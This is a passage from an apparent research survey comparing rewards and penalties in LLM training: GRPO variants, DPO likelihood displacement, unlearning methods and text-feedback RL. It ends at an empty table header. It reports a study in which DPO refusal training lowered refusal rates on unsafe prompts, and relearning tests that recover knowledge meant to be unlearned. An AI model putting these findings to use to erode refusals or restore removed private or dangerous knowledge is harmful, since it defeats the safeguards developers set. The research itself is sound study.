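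GRPO scored about 12.6 points higher than the success-only judge at each of three model sizes: 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At the smallest size, the success-only judge averaged 32.3%, while guessing would have scored 32.1%. Even when it voted over eight attempts, it was less accurate than GRPO with one. At the larger sizes, the success-only judge's training reward levelled off or fell, while GRPO's kept rising. When the wrong programs were nearly correct, however, the gap at 14 billion parameters shrank to less than two points.

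RAFT and GRPO differ in more than their use of failures. RAFT gives every right answer the same weight, whereas GRPO gives more weight to a right answer on a problem the model usually gets wrong. GRPO also used two to three times as much compute per training step. In addition, the task was to pick the correct program from a short list, which is different from writing one. With only a few options, ruling one out narrows the choice considerably, so penalties should be unusually informative here.

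*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) split a GRPO update into the part from right answers and the part from wrong answers, and compared the direction of each part with that of the full update. For each layer, it measured the average angle between the 128 main directions of the part's gradient and those of the full gradient. The part from wrong answers was 28.0° from the full update and the part from right answers was 40.5° from it, although the part from right answers was somewhat larger. The paper concludes that learning depends more on suppressing errors than on reinforcing successes.

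That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. The method compares the subspaces that two gradients lie in and ignores which way they point, so an update and its exact reverse would be 0° apart. A gradient can also be close to the full update without being useful. The angles show that wrong answers strongly influence where training goes, but accuracy results like those of Zhu and colleagues are needed to show whether that influence is good.

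### Evidence that successes can be enough

Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, studied rejection sampling, in which a model generates many answers and trains only on those that pass a correctness check. According to Venkatkrishna and colleagues, leaving out the wrong answers reduced performance only slightly, and some of the negative signals did harm.

*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces WAPO, a version of GRPO without the penalties. WAPO updates the model only on answers that score above the group's average. The team tested it on three models with three to four billion parameters, from the Qwen, SmolLM and Gemma families.

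WAPO generally beat the methods that use penalties on questions that require searching several documents. Its lead over the next-best stable method ranged from 3.2% to 10.6% in the cases the paper highlights. It roughly matched the penalty methods on mathematics, but did worse in one test of transfer, where Qwen3-4B was trained on one set of maths problems and then tested on AIME 2025. The model trained with WAPO scored 36–38% on single attempts, and the one trained with GRPO scored 45%. But with 32 attempts, the WAPO model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the GRPO model solved 21, so training on successes had not made its attempts less varied.

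This looks like a direct conflict with Zhu and colleagues, whose right-only copy lost variety quickly. The main difference is probably in how much each success counts. Zhu and colleagues gave every right answer a full reward, even on problems the model always solved. WAPO multiplies the reward by the share of attempts that failed:

| Right answers out of 8 | Weight of each right answer, Zhu and colleagues | Weight of each right answer, WAPO |
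|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

WAPO stops reinforcing a solution once the model has mastered the problem. It never penalizes wrong answers, but their number determines how much each right answer counts. YSS and colleagues also ran Zhu and colleagues' right-only method on SmolLM3-3B, where its performance levelled off below WAPO's.

YSS and colleagues also trained SmolLM3-3B on failures alone. It learned quickly and then collapsed. To find out why, they separated the tokens in wrong answers by how likely the model was to write them. Penalising only the likely tokens raised entropy until the model produced random text. Penalising only the unlikely ones helped at first but eventually made the model confident and repetitive, as the squeezing effect would predict.

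These tests put only loose limits on the methods that use penalties. GRPO normally stops penalising a token within a batch once the token's probability has fallen by a set proportion. With the settings YSS and colleagues used, that limit never applied to GRPO, and it applied to a related method, DAPO, only after the probability had fallen to a tenth of its starting value. They chose the settings that performed best, and in several runs tighter limits didn't prevent a collapse. Still, some of WAPO's advantage in stability may be specific to this way of training.

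### Correct steps in failed answers

Penalties can also do damage because they fall on every line of a wrong answer, including correct ones such as "17 × 20 is 340". In GRPO, rewards for right answers partly offset this. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and all eight begin with the same correct line. The line gets an advantage of +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which adds up to zero. If both right attempts but only three of the wrong ones contain the line, the total is about +1.7, so training reinforces it. Decugis and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggesting that failures help GRPO by showing which parts of a right answer deserve credit.

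Training only on wrong answers penalizes the correct steps they contain, with no rewards to offset the penalties. If a correct line appears in six wrong answers and two right ones, scored −1 and +1 with no baseline, its total is −6 when the right answers are excluded. Including them at a weight of 0.1 changes the total only to −5.8. The damage is smaller if the model is nearly certain of the line, because penalties have little effect on tokens the model is confident in, but the model is often unsure of correct steps in hard problems.

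Deng and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, studied a related failure in GRPO, in which training doesn't raise the probability of right answers as it should. They called it lazy likelihood displacement. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ResRL*, link it to interference between right and wrong answers in the model's output layer. For two tokens with internal representations $x_1$ and $x_2$ and error signals $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ (the gradients at the logits), the overlap between the two updates is

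$$\langle \delta_1, \delta_2 \rangle \cdot \langle x_1, x_2 \rangle$$

Penalising a token in a wrong answer can undo much of the effect of rewarding a token in a right answer if the two tokens have nearly the same representation.

Their method, also called ResRL, reduces the penalty on such tokens. For each problem, it finds the 64 main directions in which the representations of right-answer tokens vary. It penalises a wrong-answer token more when more of its representation lies outside those directions. Right answers keep the low weight of 0.1. Lin and colleagues compared the method with GRPO and with Zhu and colleagues' weighted variant, using average single-attempt accuracy over six sets of maths problems.

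| Model | GRPO | Weighted variant | ResRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.9 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1 | 52.1 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.2 | 61.9 | 64.7 |

The weighted variant scored well above GRPO on two of the three models, which supports Zhu and colleagues' finding. Its results on code were mixed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 32.8% with the weighted variant, 39.5% with GRPO and 43.2% with ResRL. On problems from the competition site Codeforces, though, the weighted variant earned a higher rating than GRPO.

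ResRL's gains would be expected if penalties on shared steps were harmful, but they are indirect evidence of that harm. ResRL also reduces the total penalty, which might have helped by itself. A fairer test would compare ResRL with a version that shrinks every penalty equally, by ResRL's average reduction.

### How much weight to give each side

Decugis and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested the balance between rewards and penalties on models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, mainly on programming. They started from a version of GRPO that gives rewards and penalties equal total weight, then varied only the weight of the penalties. Entropy collapsed when rewards had more weight and rose when penalties did. Too much weight on penalties made the model lose skills from its earlier fine-tuning.

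The best penalty strength depended on the model. It was two to three times normal for the 7-billion-parameter runs and 1.25 times normal for a 32-billion-parameter run. Decugis and colleagues argue that a smaller model's correct answers tend to follow a few brittle patterns, and that reinforcing those patterns makes the model collapse sooner. They advise starting with equal weights and strengthening the penalties only if entropy begins to collapse.

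This accounts for much of the disagreement. Heavier penalties help when a model is settling too early on a few solutions, as the copy that Zhu and colleagues trained only on right answers did. They hurt when entropy is already high or rising, as it was when YSS and colleagues trained only on failures. A single run can pass through both conditions, so a fixed penalty weight may help at one stage and hurt at another.

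In runs from the same work, higher entropy went with less varied solutions, which complicates the usual explanation that penalties preserve variety by preserving entropy. A model can have high entropy because it is unsure about wording or because it is producing noise.

The choice of problems also had a large effect on pass@k. Standard weighting concentrates on problems the model solves about half the time, so it mostly turns fairly easy problems into very easy ones. The best pass@100 on LiveCodeBench came from concentrating on problems with a success rate between 25% and 40%. Zhu and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of the feedback's sign, because the number of examples each method gets depends on how hard the problem is. When a model gets seven of eight attempts right, right-only training has seven examples and wrong-only training has one, and these numbers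 are reversed on a hard problem where the model gets only one right.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, tried similar weightings on medical questions that have no single right answer. At the Chinese company Baidu, they trained Qwen3-8B and scored each response on its format, its similarity to a reference answer and an AI judge's verdict. They counted responses that scored at or above the group's average as positive and the rest as negative.

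On one of the two test sets, the AI judge scored positive-only training at 0.783 and negative-only training at 0.544. Negative-only training did better on the two measures of similarity to the reference answer. So when quality is a matter of judgement, whether to use rewards or penalties can depend on which measure of quality the trainer cares about.

Zeng and colleagues report that training worked best with about five times as much weight on negatives as on positives, but the evidence for that ratio is thin. The results table for the different weightings leaves out the AI judge, the measure on which positive-only training had done best. The scores are also erratic. As the weight on positives rises from 0 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, one similarity score goes from 0.327 to 0.263, 0.322 and 0.337. A dip that large for such a small change suggests that chance differences between runs are about as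 big as the effect of the weighting.

### Problems the model never solves

When every attempt at a problem fails, neither success-only training nor GRPO produces an update. Plain penalties still do, so failures should be most valuable on these problems.

*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens just before a model solves such a problem for the first time. The researchers, a different group from the one behind the 2025 experiment, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for ten steps on the same 1,024 problems, with eight attempts at each. All the failed attempts received the same mark, but the model was uncertain at different points in them. Its uncertainty was concentrated near the start of attempts at problems it would soon solve, whereas it committed to an approach earlier on problems that stayed unsolved.

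They turned this into a score by converting the entropy at each token into an effective number of options. If the model has three options on average over the first fifth of an attempt and two over the whole attempt, the score is 1.5. In groups where every attempt is wrong, their method penalises higher-scoring attempts more, even though these are the most promising failures. They reason that an uncertain model has other approaches available, so a penalty can redirect it, whereas penalising a confident mistake changes very little.

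Adding graded penalties to GRPO raised pass@256 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 points on AIME 2025, or three and two more problems out of 30. The model also solved new problems sooner, but over a longer run it solved about as many as with GRPO alone. Graded penalties seem to speed up the first correct solution to a problem more than they increase the number of problems the model can eventually solve.

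### Where a correction would differ

These experiments compare penalties with rewards, and none of them gave a model the answer it should have written, so they can't show whether either works better than a correction. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* calls the effect of penalties "error correction", but the model still had to find the better answer itself. Right-only training doesn't supply corrections either, since it can only reward answers the model has already produced.

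The difference would matter most on problems the model never solves, where a correction could supply the missing step at once. Written critiques, which researchers have tested separately, could provide some of the same help. A correction might add little on problems the model already solves sometimes, because a few more attempts would produce the answer without one.

The range of models and tasks is also narrow. Most of the models belonged to the Qwen family, and the largest had 35 billion parameters. Apart from the medical questions, every task had an answer that a program could check. The best weight on penalties was lower at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion, but these results do not show whether it keeps falling in much larger models.

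## Experiments on preference training and unlearning

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer to check responses against, so trainers usually compare responses with each other. In preference training, each comparison gives the model one response to favour and one to avoid. In unlearning, where developers try to remove knowledge from a trained model, the training signal is often only the response to avoid. Preference training and unlearning therefore show how penalties affect a model with and without a better response to learn from.

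### How the DPO loss can fall while both responses do

For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(r^+ - r^-)\big)$$

Here $r^+$ measures how much more likely the preferred response has become since training began. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the current model, $\pi_\theta$, and its probability under the frozen starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The term $r^-$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the training, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both $r^+$ and $r^-$ start at zero, so the loss starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69.

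Suppose the preferred answer, 408, falls from a probability of 5% to 1%, while the rejected answer, 398, falls from 50% to 0.1%. Then $r^+$ is −1.6 and $r^-$ is −6.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss drops to 0.49, although the model is now less likely to give the right answer. About 54 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that don't appear in the loss. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that as the rejected response approaches zero probability, the loss can keep falling whatever happens to the preferred one.

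The DPO loss allows the preferred answer to become less likely, but the cause must lie in parameters that the answers share. Each DPO step pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one with equal weight. If every answer had its own logit, the step would raise the logit of 408, lower that of 398 by the same amount and leave the rest unchanged, so 408 would always become more likely.

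### Preferring "No" to "Never"

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*. Earlier work had attributed it to limited model capacity, or to training on many examples and long responses. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is a necessary cause by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed.

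| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |

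(The probabilities show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.)

The shift in the last row is harmless, because most of the probability that "Yes" lost went to other ways of writing "yes". In the other rows, some of the probability went to words that mean the opposite of the preferred answer. This happened when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings.

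A simplified example shows how DPO can make a word with the opposite meaning to the preferred one more likely. A network computes each word's logit by multiplying its internal state by a vector for that word. A DPO step moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. Suppose each vector is a single number that measures agreement: +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1, so the step adds 1 to the state and moves it towards agreement. The logits then change by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". The logit for "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the logit for "Yes" rises relative to both.

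Real word vectors have thousands of dimensions, and training changes them too. Razin and colleagues derived the general result by treating the model's internal states as numbers that training can adjust freely. In their analysis, training pushes the preferred word's probability down more strongly when its vector overlaps more with the rejected word's.

### Measuring which pairs cause the fall

For longer responses, the overlap between internal states matters as well. Razin and colleagues turned this into a measure called the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

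$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^- \rangle - \lVert S^+ \rVert^2$$

$S^+$ is the sum of the model's internal states as it processes the preferred response, and $S^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. The first term is large when the two sums point in the same direction. The second term subtracts the overlap of $S^+$ with itself, an overlap that helps to raise the preferred response's probability.

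They computed the score for every pair in two preference datasets and trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chatbot responses, groups with higher scores always produced larger falls in the probability of the preferred responses. The groups with the lowest scores made the preferred responses more likely. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor a comparison of only their final internal states predicted the fall. Two responses can therefore share few words and still be a harmful pair for a particular model.

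The raw score depends on response length. Internal states nearly always overlap to some degree, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the first part of the formula. Razin and colleagues filtered data using a version normalised for length.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT already refused most of the unsafe requests in the SORRY-Bench test set. Razin and colleagues tried to make them refuse more. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and when both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them.

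On the training prompts, DPO on these pairs cut Llama's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. This training did not reward helpfulness, although training usually has to balance helpfulness against safety.

Because the models were already cautious, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In these pairs, the penalized response is a refusal, and the contrast between the two responses gives little information about whether to refuse. Training only on these pairs lowered the refusal rate. Training only on pairs with two non-refusals, where even the preferred response was a bad example, also lowered it.

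When Razin and colleagues then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores, the refusal rate rose above its starting level. These pairs tended to set a refusal against a non-refusal, so training penalised the behaviour the trainers wanted to remove. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response, also prevented the drop but increased refusals less. That makes sense if the supervised term only counteracts a harmful contrast, whereas the filter removes it.

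Filtering also left far less data, which alone might have limited the damage. But training on an unfiltered set of human-labelled responses from other models also raised the probability of the preferred responses. This supports the explanation that the pairs need to be distinct. Keeping up to 15% of the original pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again when more than 15% were kept.

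### Later remedies

Discarding 85–95% of a dataset is wasteful, and later work has tried to use the difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps them and trains in a planned order. On UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B, its method beat two earlier remedies that add a term to the DPO loss, one of which adds the supervised term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) leaves ambiguous pairs out of the loss and uses them only to compare possible changes to the model.

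Other papers change the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the measure of distance from the reference model and proves that any such measure must meet a certain condition to limit displacement. The resulting method roughly matched DPO on standard benchmarks and held up better in long training. However, the paper doesn't prove that meeting the condition is enough, and its theory describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the problem to DPO scoring the two responses without properly accounting for all the others the model could give.

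Several methods weaken only the penalty on rejected responses. In a test on models that process images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that standard DPO ended with a reward of about +2 for preferred responses (a version of $r^+$) and −25 for rejected ones (a version of $r^-$). Almost the whole gap came from suppressing the rejected response, so *ACPO* limits how strongly training suppresses it.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* makes the limit depend on how unlikely the rejected response already is. It multiplies $r^-$ by

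$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the response's tokens. At an average of 0.20, the penalty keeps more than 99% of its strength. At 0.05, it keeps about 8%. The aim is to avoid the squeezing effect.

The effect on Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, was large. The table gives changes in log-probability.

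| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both responses | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gradient-gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO produced the widest gap of these four methods, but it also made preferred and unrelated responses much less likely. Ren and Sutherland proposed fine-tuning on both the preferred and rejected responses first, but that did not stop the preferred responses from becoming less likely here. Cal-DPO did prevent this by pulling the rewards towards fixed targets, so weakening the penalty on unlikely responses isn't the only solution.

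Gentler penalties also probably don't fully explain the gate's results. DPO updates shrink as the gap between $r^+$ and $r^-$ grows. The gate reduces the gap used in the loss, so the preferred response receives strong updates for longer. The problem also varied between models. On LLaMA-7B with the same dataset, DPO barely changed the preferred responses (−0.06). AI judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52–69% of comparisons, but those tests used only 30 prompts.

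Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, used a similar weight on penalties when fine-tuning a 72-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. On MMBench, a test of visual understanding, ordinary DPO scored 84.9%, the same as the model before fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning scored 86.2% and their method 89.6%. They also changed the fine-tuning stage before DPO and mostly used rejected responses from the current model, but they report that the weight on penalties contributed most of the gain.

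### Separating reward from penalty

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what the reward and penalty halves of the DPO update each contributed at different stages of training. They collected the fully trained model's answers to held-out prompts, then calculated whether each half of the update at earlier checkpoints moved the model towards or away from those answers.

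On prompts similar to the training data, the reward half accounted for most of the change in the model. On prompts from a different dataset of helpful conversations, the reward half at first moved the model towards its eventual answers and the penalty half moved it away, but these roles reversed later in training. Wang and colleagues saw this reversal on Pythia-2.8B and a similar change on Qwen3-1.7B. They suggest that penalties may help to explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning to related tasks.

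The measurement alone can't establish that, because a model's final answers aren't necessarily good. A more direct test removed either the penalties early in training or the rewards late in training, the periods when each was pushing the model away from its final answers. Either removal lowered the model's win rate, so both the penalties and the rewards were useful even when they seemed to be working against the outcome.

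Wang and colleagues also tested a schedule that gradually shifts weight from rewards to penalties, and it outperformed standard DPO on the models they tried. This seems to conflict with the removal test, since the schedule weakens the same halves at the same stages. One difference is that the schedule strengthens one half as it weakens the other, keeping the total weight constant.

In on-policy training with PPO and GRPO, by contrast, the penalties pushed the model away from the final answers throughout, while the rewards pushed it towards them. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the penalties keeping alternatives open, which fits the higher entropy that other researchers found when they trained on wrong answers alone. A penalty's effect in DPO may therefore be a poor guide to its effect in reinforcement learning.

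### Where the rejected responses come from

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of training methods that differed in whether they used fresh samples from the current model and whether they lowered the probability of bad responses. Methods with either feature generally beat methods that only raised the probability of good responses from a fixed dataset. The researchers attribute both advantages to the model concentrating probability on some good responses, whereas plain imitation spreads it over everything in the data.

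Penalties can do harm even when the responses are on-policy. The refusal pairs that backfired came from the models themselves, although Razin and colleagues generated them before training and didn't replace them as the models changed. The bigger problem was that so many pairs contrasted two responses of the same type.

The quality of the preferred response also limits what a model can learn from a preference pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that a model is unlikely to become much better than the preferred responses it trains on. Once the rejected response is clearly worse than the preferred one, making it even worse adds little. By this account, a large contrast between responses often helps because it tends to come with a better preferred response. Researchers comparing "strong" and "weak" penalties could easily mistake this benefit of information about good answers for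 a benefit of the penalty.

### Penalties without an alternative

Researchers trained language models to avoid particular text before DPO existed. In unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, the penalty for an unwanted token with probability $p$ is $-\log(1-p)$. It lowers the token's logit in proportion to $p$, so its effect weakens as the token becomes less likely. The CRINGE loss of 2022 compares each token in a bad response with an alternative drawn from the model's top predictions, so it steers the model towards the alternative as well as away from the bad token.

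Research on unlearning revived the use of a plain penalty. Developers may need to remove private information, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge from a model, and retraining the model without that material is too expensive. They divide the data into a *forget set* and a *retain set* and try to produce a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the retain set. A standard test, TOFU, uses biographies of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. Because these authors don't exist, researchers can train a comparison model that has never encountered the ones to be forgotten.

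*Gradient ascent* reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability of every answer in the forget set. Like repeated penalties on stored answers, it has no stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, with this method, the model's general ability soon fell to zero, and its resemblance to the comparison model improved briefly before collapsing.

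Automatic scores can miss this failure. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model that had undergone gradient ascent about the professions of a fictitious author's parents. It answered by repeating the word "always". The three standard forgetting scores were all 0.00, which counts as perfect.

*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) takes the DPO loss and deletes the term for the preferred response. Its update is the same as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

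$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^\beta}$$

The weight starts at 1. With $\beta = 1$, it drops to 0.18 when the answer has a tenth of its original probability and to 0.02 when it has a hundredth. Smaller values of $\beta$ make the weight fall more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

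The experiments on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat used a statistical test to check whether the unlearned model could be told apart from the comparison model. For forgetting 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set passed the test while largely preserving general ability. With tuned weights, this combination also passed for forgetting 50% and 90%.

Training on the retain set improved forgetting as well as general ability, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this training preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, much as a model never trained on the author would.

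### Paraphrases and replacement answers

After NPO, a model can still answer fluently with the information it was meant to forget. Li and colleagues asked which language the fictitious author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The original model answered that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After NPO, the original sentence had a probability score of only 0.06, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

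Li and colleagues attribute this to squeezing, since the model's most likely alternatives to a sentence are often paraphrases of it. Ren and Sutherland had found that paraphrases of a rejected response tend to become less likely during DPO. The two findings are compatible, because a paraphrase can lose probability and still become the model's first choice if the original loses more. To address the problem, Li and colleagues penalise the model's most confident answers along with the original.

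A trainer can also give the model a replacement answer. The simplest is "I don't know", but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way, with or without a penalty on the original answer, tended to give the same reply to common-sense questions. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) instead generates several plausible false answers to each question and uses DPO to train the model to prefer them to the true one. For Hsiao Yun-Hwa, one false answer might be that she writes in Mandarin. The method uses several because a model trained on only one may repeat it with confidence.

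*CiPO* (2026) extends the approach to models that reason before answering. It keeps the replacement answers fixed but collects new rejected answers from the current model in every round, so the penalty applies to whatever the model still reveals, including new paraphrases.

A replacement answer carries more information than a penalty, but it is only a guess at what a model without the knowledge would say. A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues nearly isolates the penalty's contribution. They trained a classifier to unlearn some examples by replacing their labels with random ones. With the random labels alone, the classifier never came close to the comparison model on the forget set. It did come close when they used random labels as the preferred half of a DPO pair and the true label as the rejected half. Random labels are a crude replacement, though, and the penalty might matter less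 with a better guess.

### Forgetting, retained ability and relearning

After unlearning, a model may still retain facts that it no longer outputs. One test is to fine-tune the model on a few of the forgotten examples and see whether it recovers the others. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 14 unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-1B. The models had to forget 400 questions about TOFU authors. An attacker then retrained each model on 20 of those questions and tested it on the rest.

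| Method | Remaining knowledge (lower is better) | General ability | Match with forgotten answers after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent plus retain set | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| NPO | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| UNDIAL | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

SimNPO is a version of NPO without the reference model. UNDIAL trains the model towards a flattened version of its own predictions, which gives the model a target without inventing a false fact. The last column uses ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1.

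Of these four methods, NPO removed the most knowledge and resisted relearning best, but it lost more general ability than gradient ascent with a retain set. The 2024 experiments, which used a larger model and judged forgetting differently, were more favourable to NPO. Rankings also depend on the weight given to each goal. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) ranked SimNPO first among eight methods, although in Yin and colleagues' results it left more knowledge in place than the others in the table.

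The relearning scores need careful interpretation because the 20 examples also teach a model the usual wording of the answers. Dorna and colleagues found that ROUGE often fails to distinguish models that have learned the facts from models never trained on them. For comparison, they ran the same relearning test on a model never trained on the forgotten data. Many of the unlearned models picked up the answers faster than this model did, which is better evidence that some of the knowledge had survived.

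Yin and colleagues connect this to where the penalties stop. They measured the margin between the correct token and its strongest alternative at the least certain token of each forgotten answer. In 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, this margin was still larger than in a model that had never trained on the forgotten authors. The model in the one exception had lost its general ability. For NPO, part of the reason is that the penalty fades as an answer becomes unlikely, which prevents a collapse, while training on the retain set keeps supporting similar text. The fading can't be the whole explanation, because gradient ascent with a retain set also left the forgetting incomplete in the smaller models, and its penalty doesn't fade.

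The proposed remedy adds a penalty that stays strong until the correct token's lead is no larger than in the comparison model. Averaged over the 14 methods, it reduced the match after relearning from 0.41 to 0.18. The more thorough penalty again did damage elsewhere, as general ability fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a single evaluation program, which is stricter than the one used for the table.

Forgotten facts can also resurface without retraining. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions that require a forgotten fact as an intermediate step. For example, a model might fail to give a person's nationality but correctly name the continent their country is in. The researchers measured forgetting as the percentage fall in accuracy from the original model.

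On Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent and NPO both cut accuracy on direct questions by 72%. On questions answered by ruling out the other options, gradient ascent cut it by only 33% and NPO by 31%. On questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence, gradient ascent cut it by 89% and NPO by 27%. Gradient ascent's 89% isn't necessarily a success, because a large drop on indirect questions may partly reflect damage to the model's reasoning. How the methods compared also depended on the model. On Qwen3-32B, gradient ascent cut accuracy on direct questions by 18% and NPO by 59%.

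*K-Bench* (2026) criticises the three most widely used unlearning benchmarks for a related weakness: they test only one output channel and count unlearning as successful when that channel stops leaking. A penalty on a particular answer is most likely to look effective when the model is tested for that answer in the same way as in training.

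## Experiments on learning from written feedback

A preference pair shows a model which of two answers is better without explaining what was wrong with the worse one. A written comment can explain the problem, but a policy-gradient update requires a numerical reward, and the model won't have the comment the next time someone asks the question. Usually, the model answers a question, a critic comments on the answer, and the model uses the comment to write a revision. Trainers then raise the probability of that revision as a reply to the original question, with the comment removed. If this works, the model gives the corrected answer on its first attempt.

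The approach goes back to Scheurer and colleagues' *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). According to Song, Chen and colleagues' *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the earlier method fine-tunes the model on a revision only if it is better than the first answer.

### Learning from good and bad revisions

Song and colleagues also use the failed revisions. Their learner was Llama 3.1 8B, and their critic was a Qwen3 model with about 30 times as many parameters. The critic read the question and the attempt and wrote up to 200 words on what was wrong and how to fix it. In their first method, called self-distillation, each revision gets the advantage

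$$A_i = r(\text{revision}_i) - \text{mean}\big(r(\text{first attempts})\big)$$

Suppose two of eight first attempts and six of the eight revisions are right. The baseline is 0.25, so each right revision gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.

GRPO normally uses the revisions' average reward as the baseline. If the critiques made all eight revisions correct, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from a question it still usually gets wrong on its own. With the first-attempt baseline, each of these revisions gets an advantage of +0.75, and the updates stop only when the model no longer needs the critique. The penalty for a failed revision equals the first-attempt success rate, so it is close to zero on a question the model can't yet solve and grows as the model improves.

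The revisions are partly off-policy, because the model wrote them in response to a critique and might rarely write them without one. Weighting each update by the usual probability ratio made training unstable, even when the ratio was capped, so Song and colleagues left out the weighting and accepted some bias.

### Predicting the critique

Their second method combines reinforcement learning with a supervised term that trains the model to predict the critic's comment from the question and the attempt. Dialogue researchers tried a similar idea in 2016 under the name "forward prediction".

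Song and colleagues argue that learning to predict critiques may improve a model's answers because rewards carry little information when success is rare. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, as theirs initially did on one puzzle, it needs on the order of a thousand attempts to estimate even one component of the update reliably. But every failed attempt comes with a critique. They prove that, for an idealised model early in training, predicting critiques changes its internal representations in directions that rewards barely affect, but they don't prove that these changes lead to better answers.

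A model trained this way can also criticise its own work after training, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### Better revisions, similar first attempts

The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were correct, with no critique available. The GRPO column with critiques shows results for ordinary multi-turn training, which rewards both the first answer and the revision.

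| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | Self-distillation | Critique prediction |
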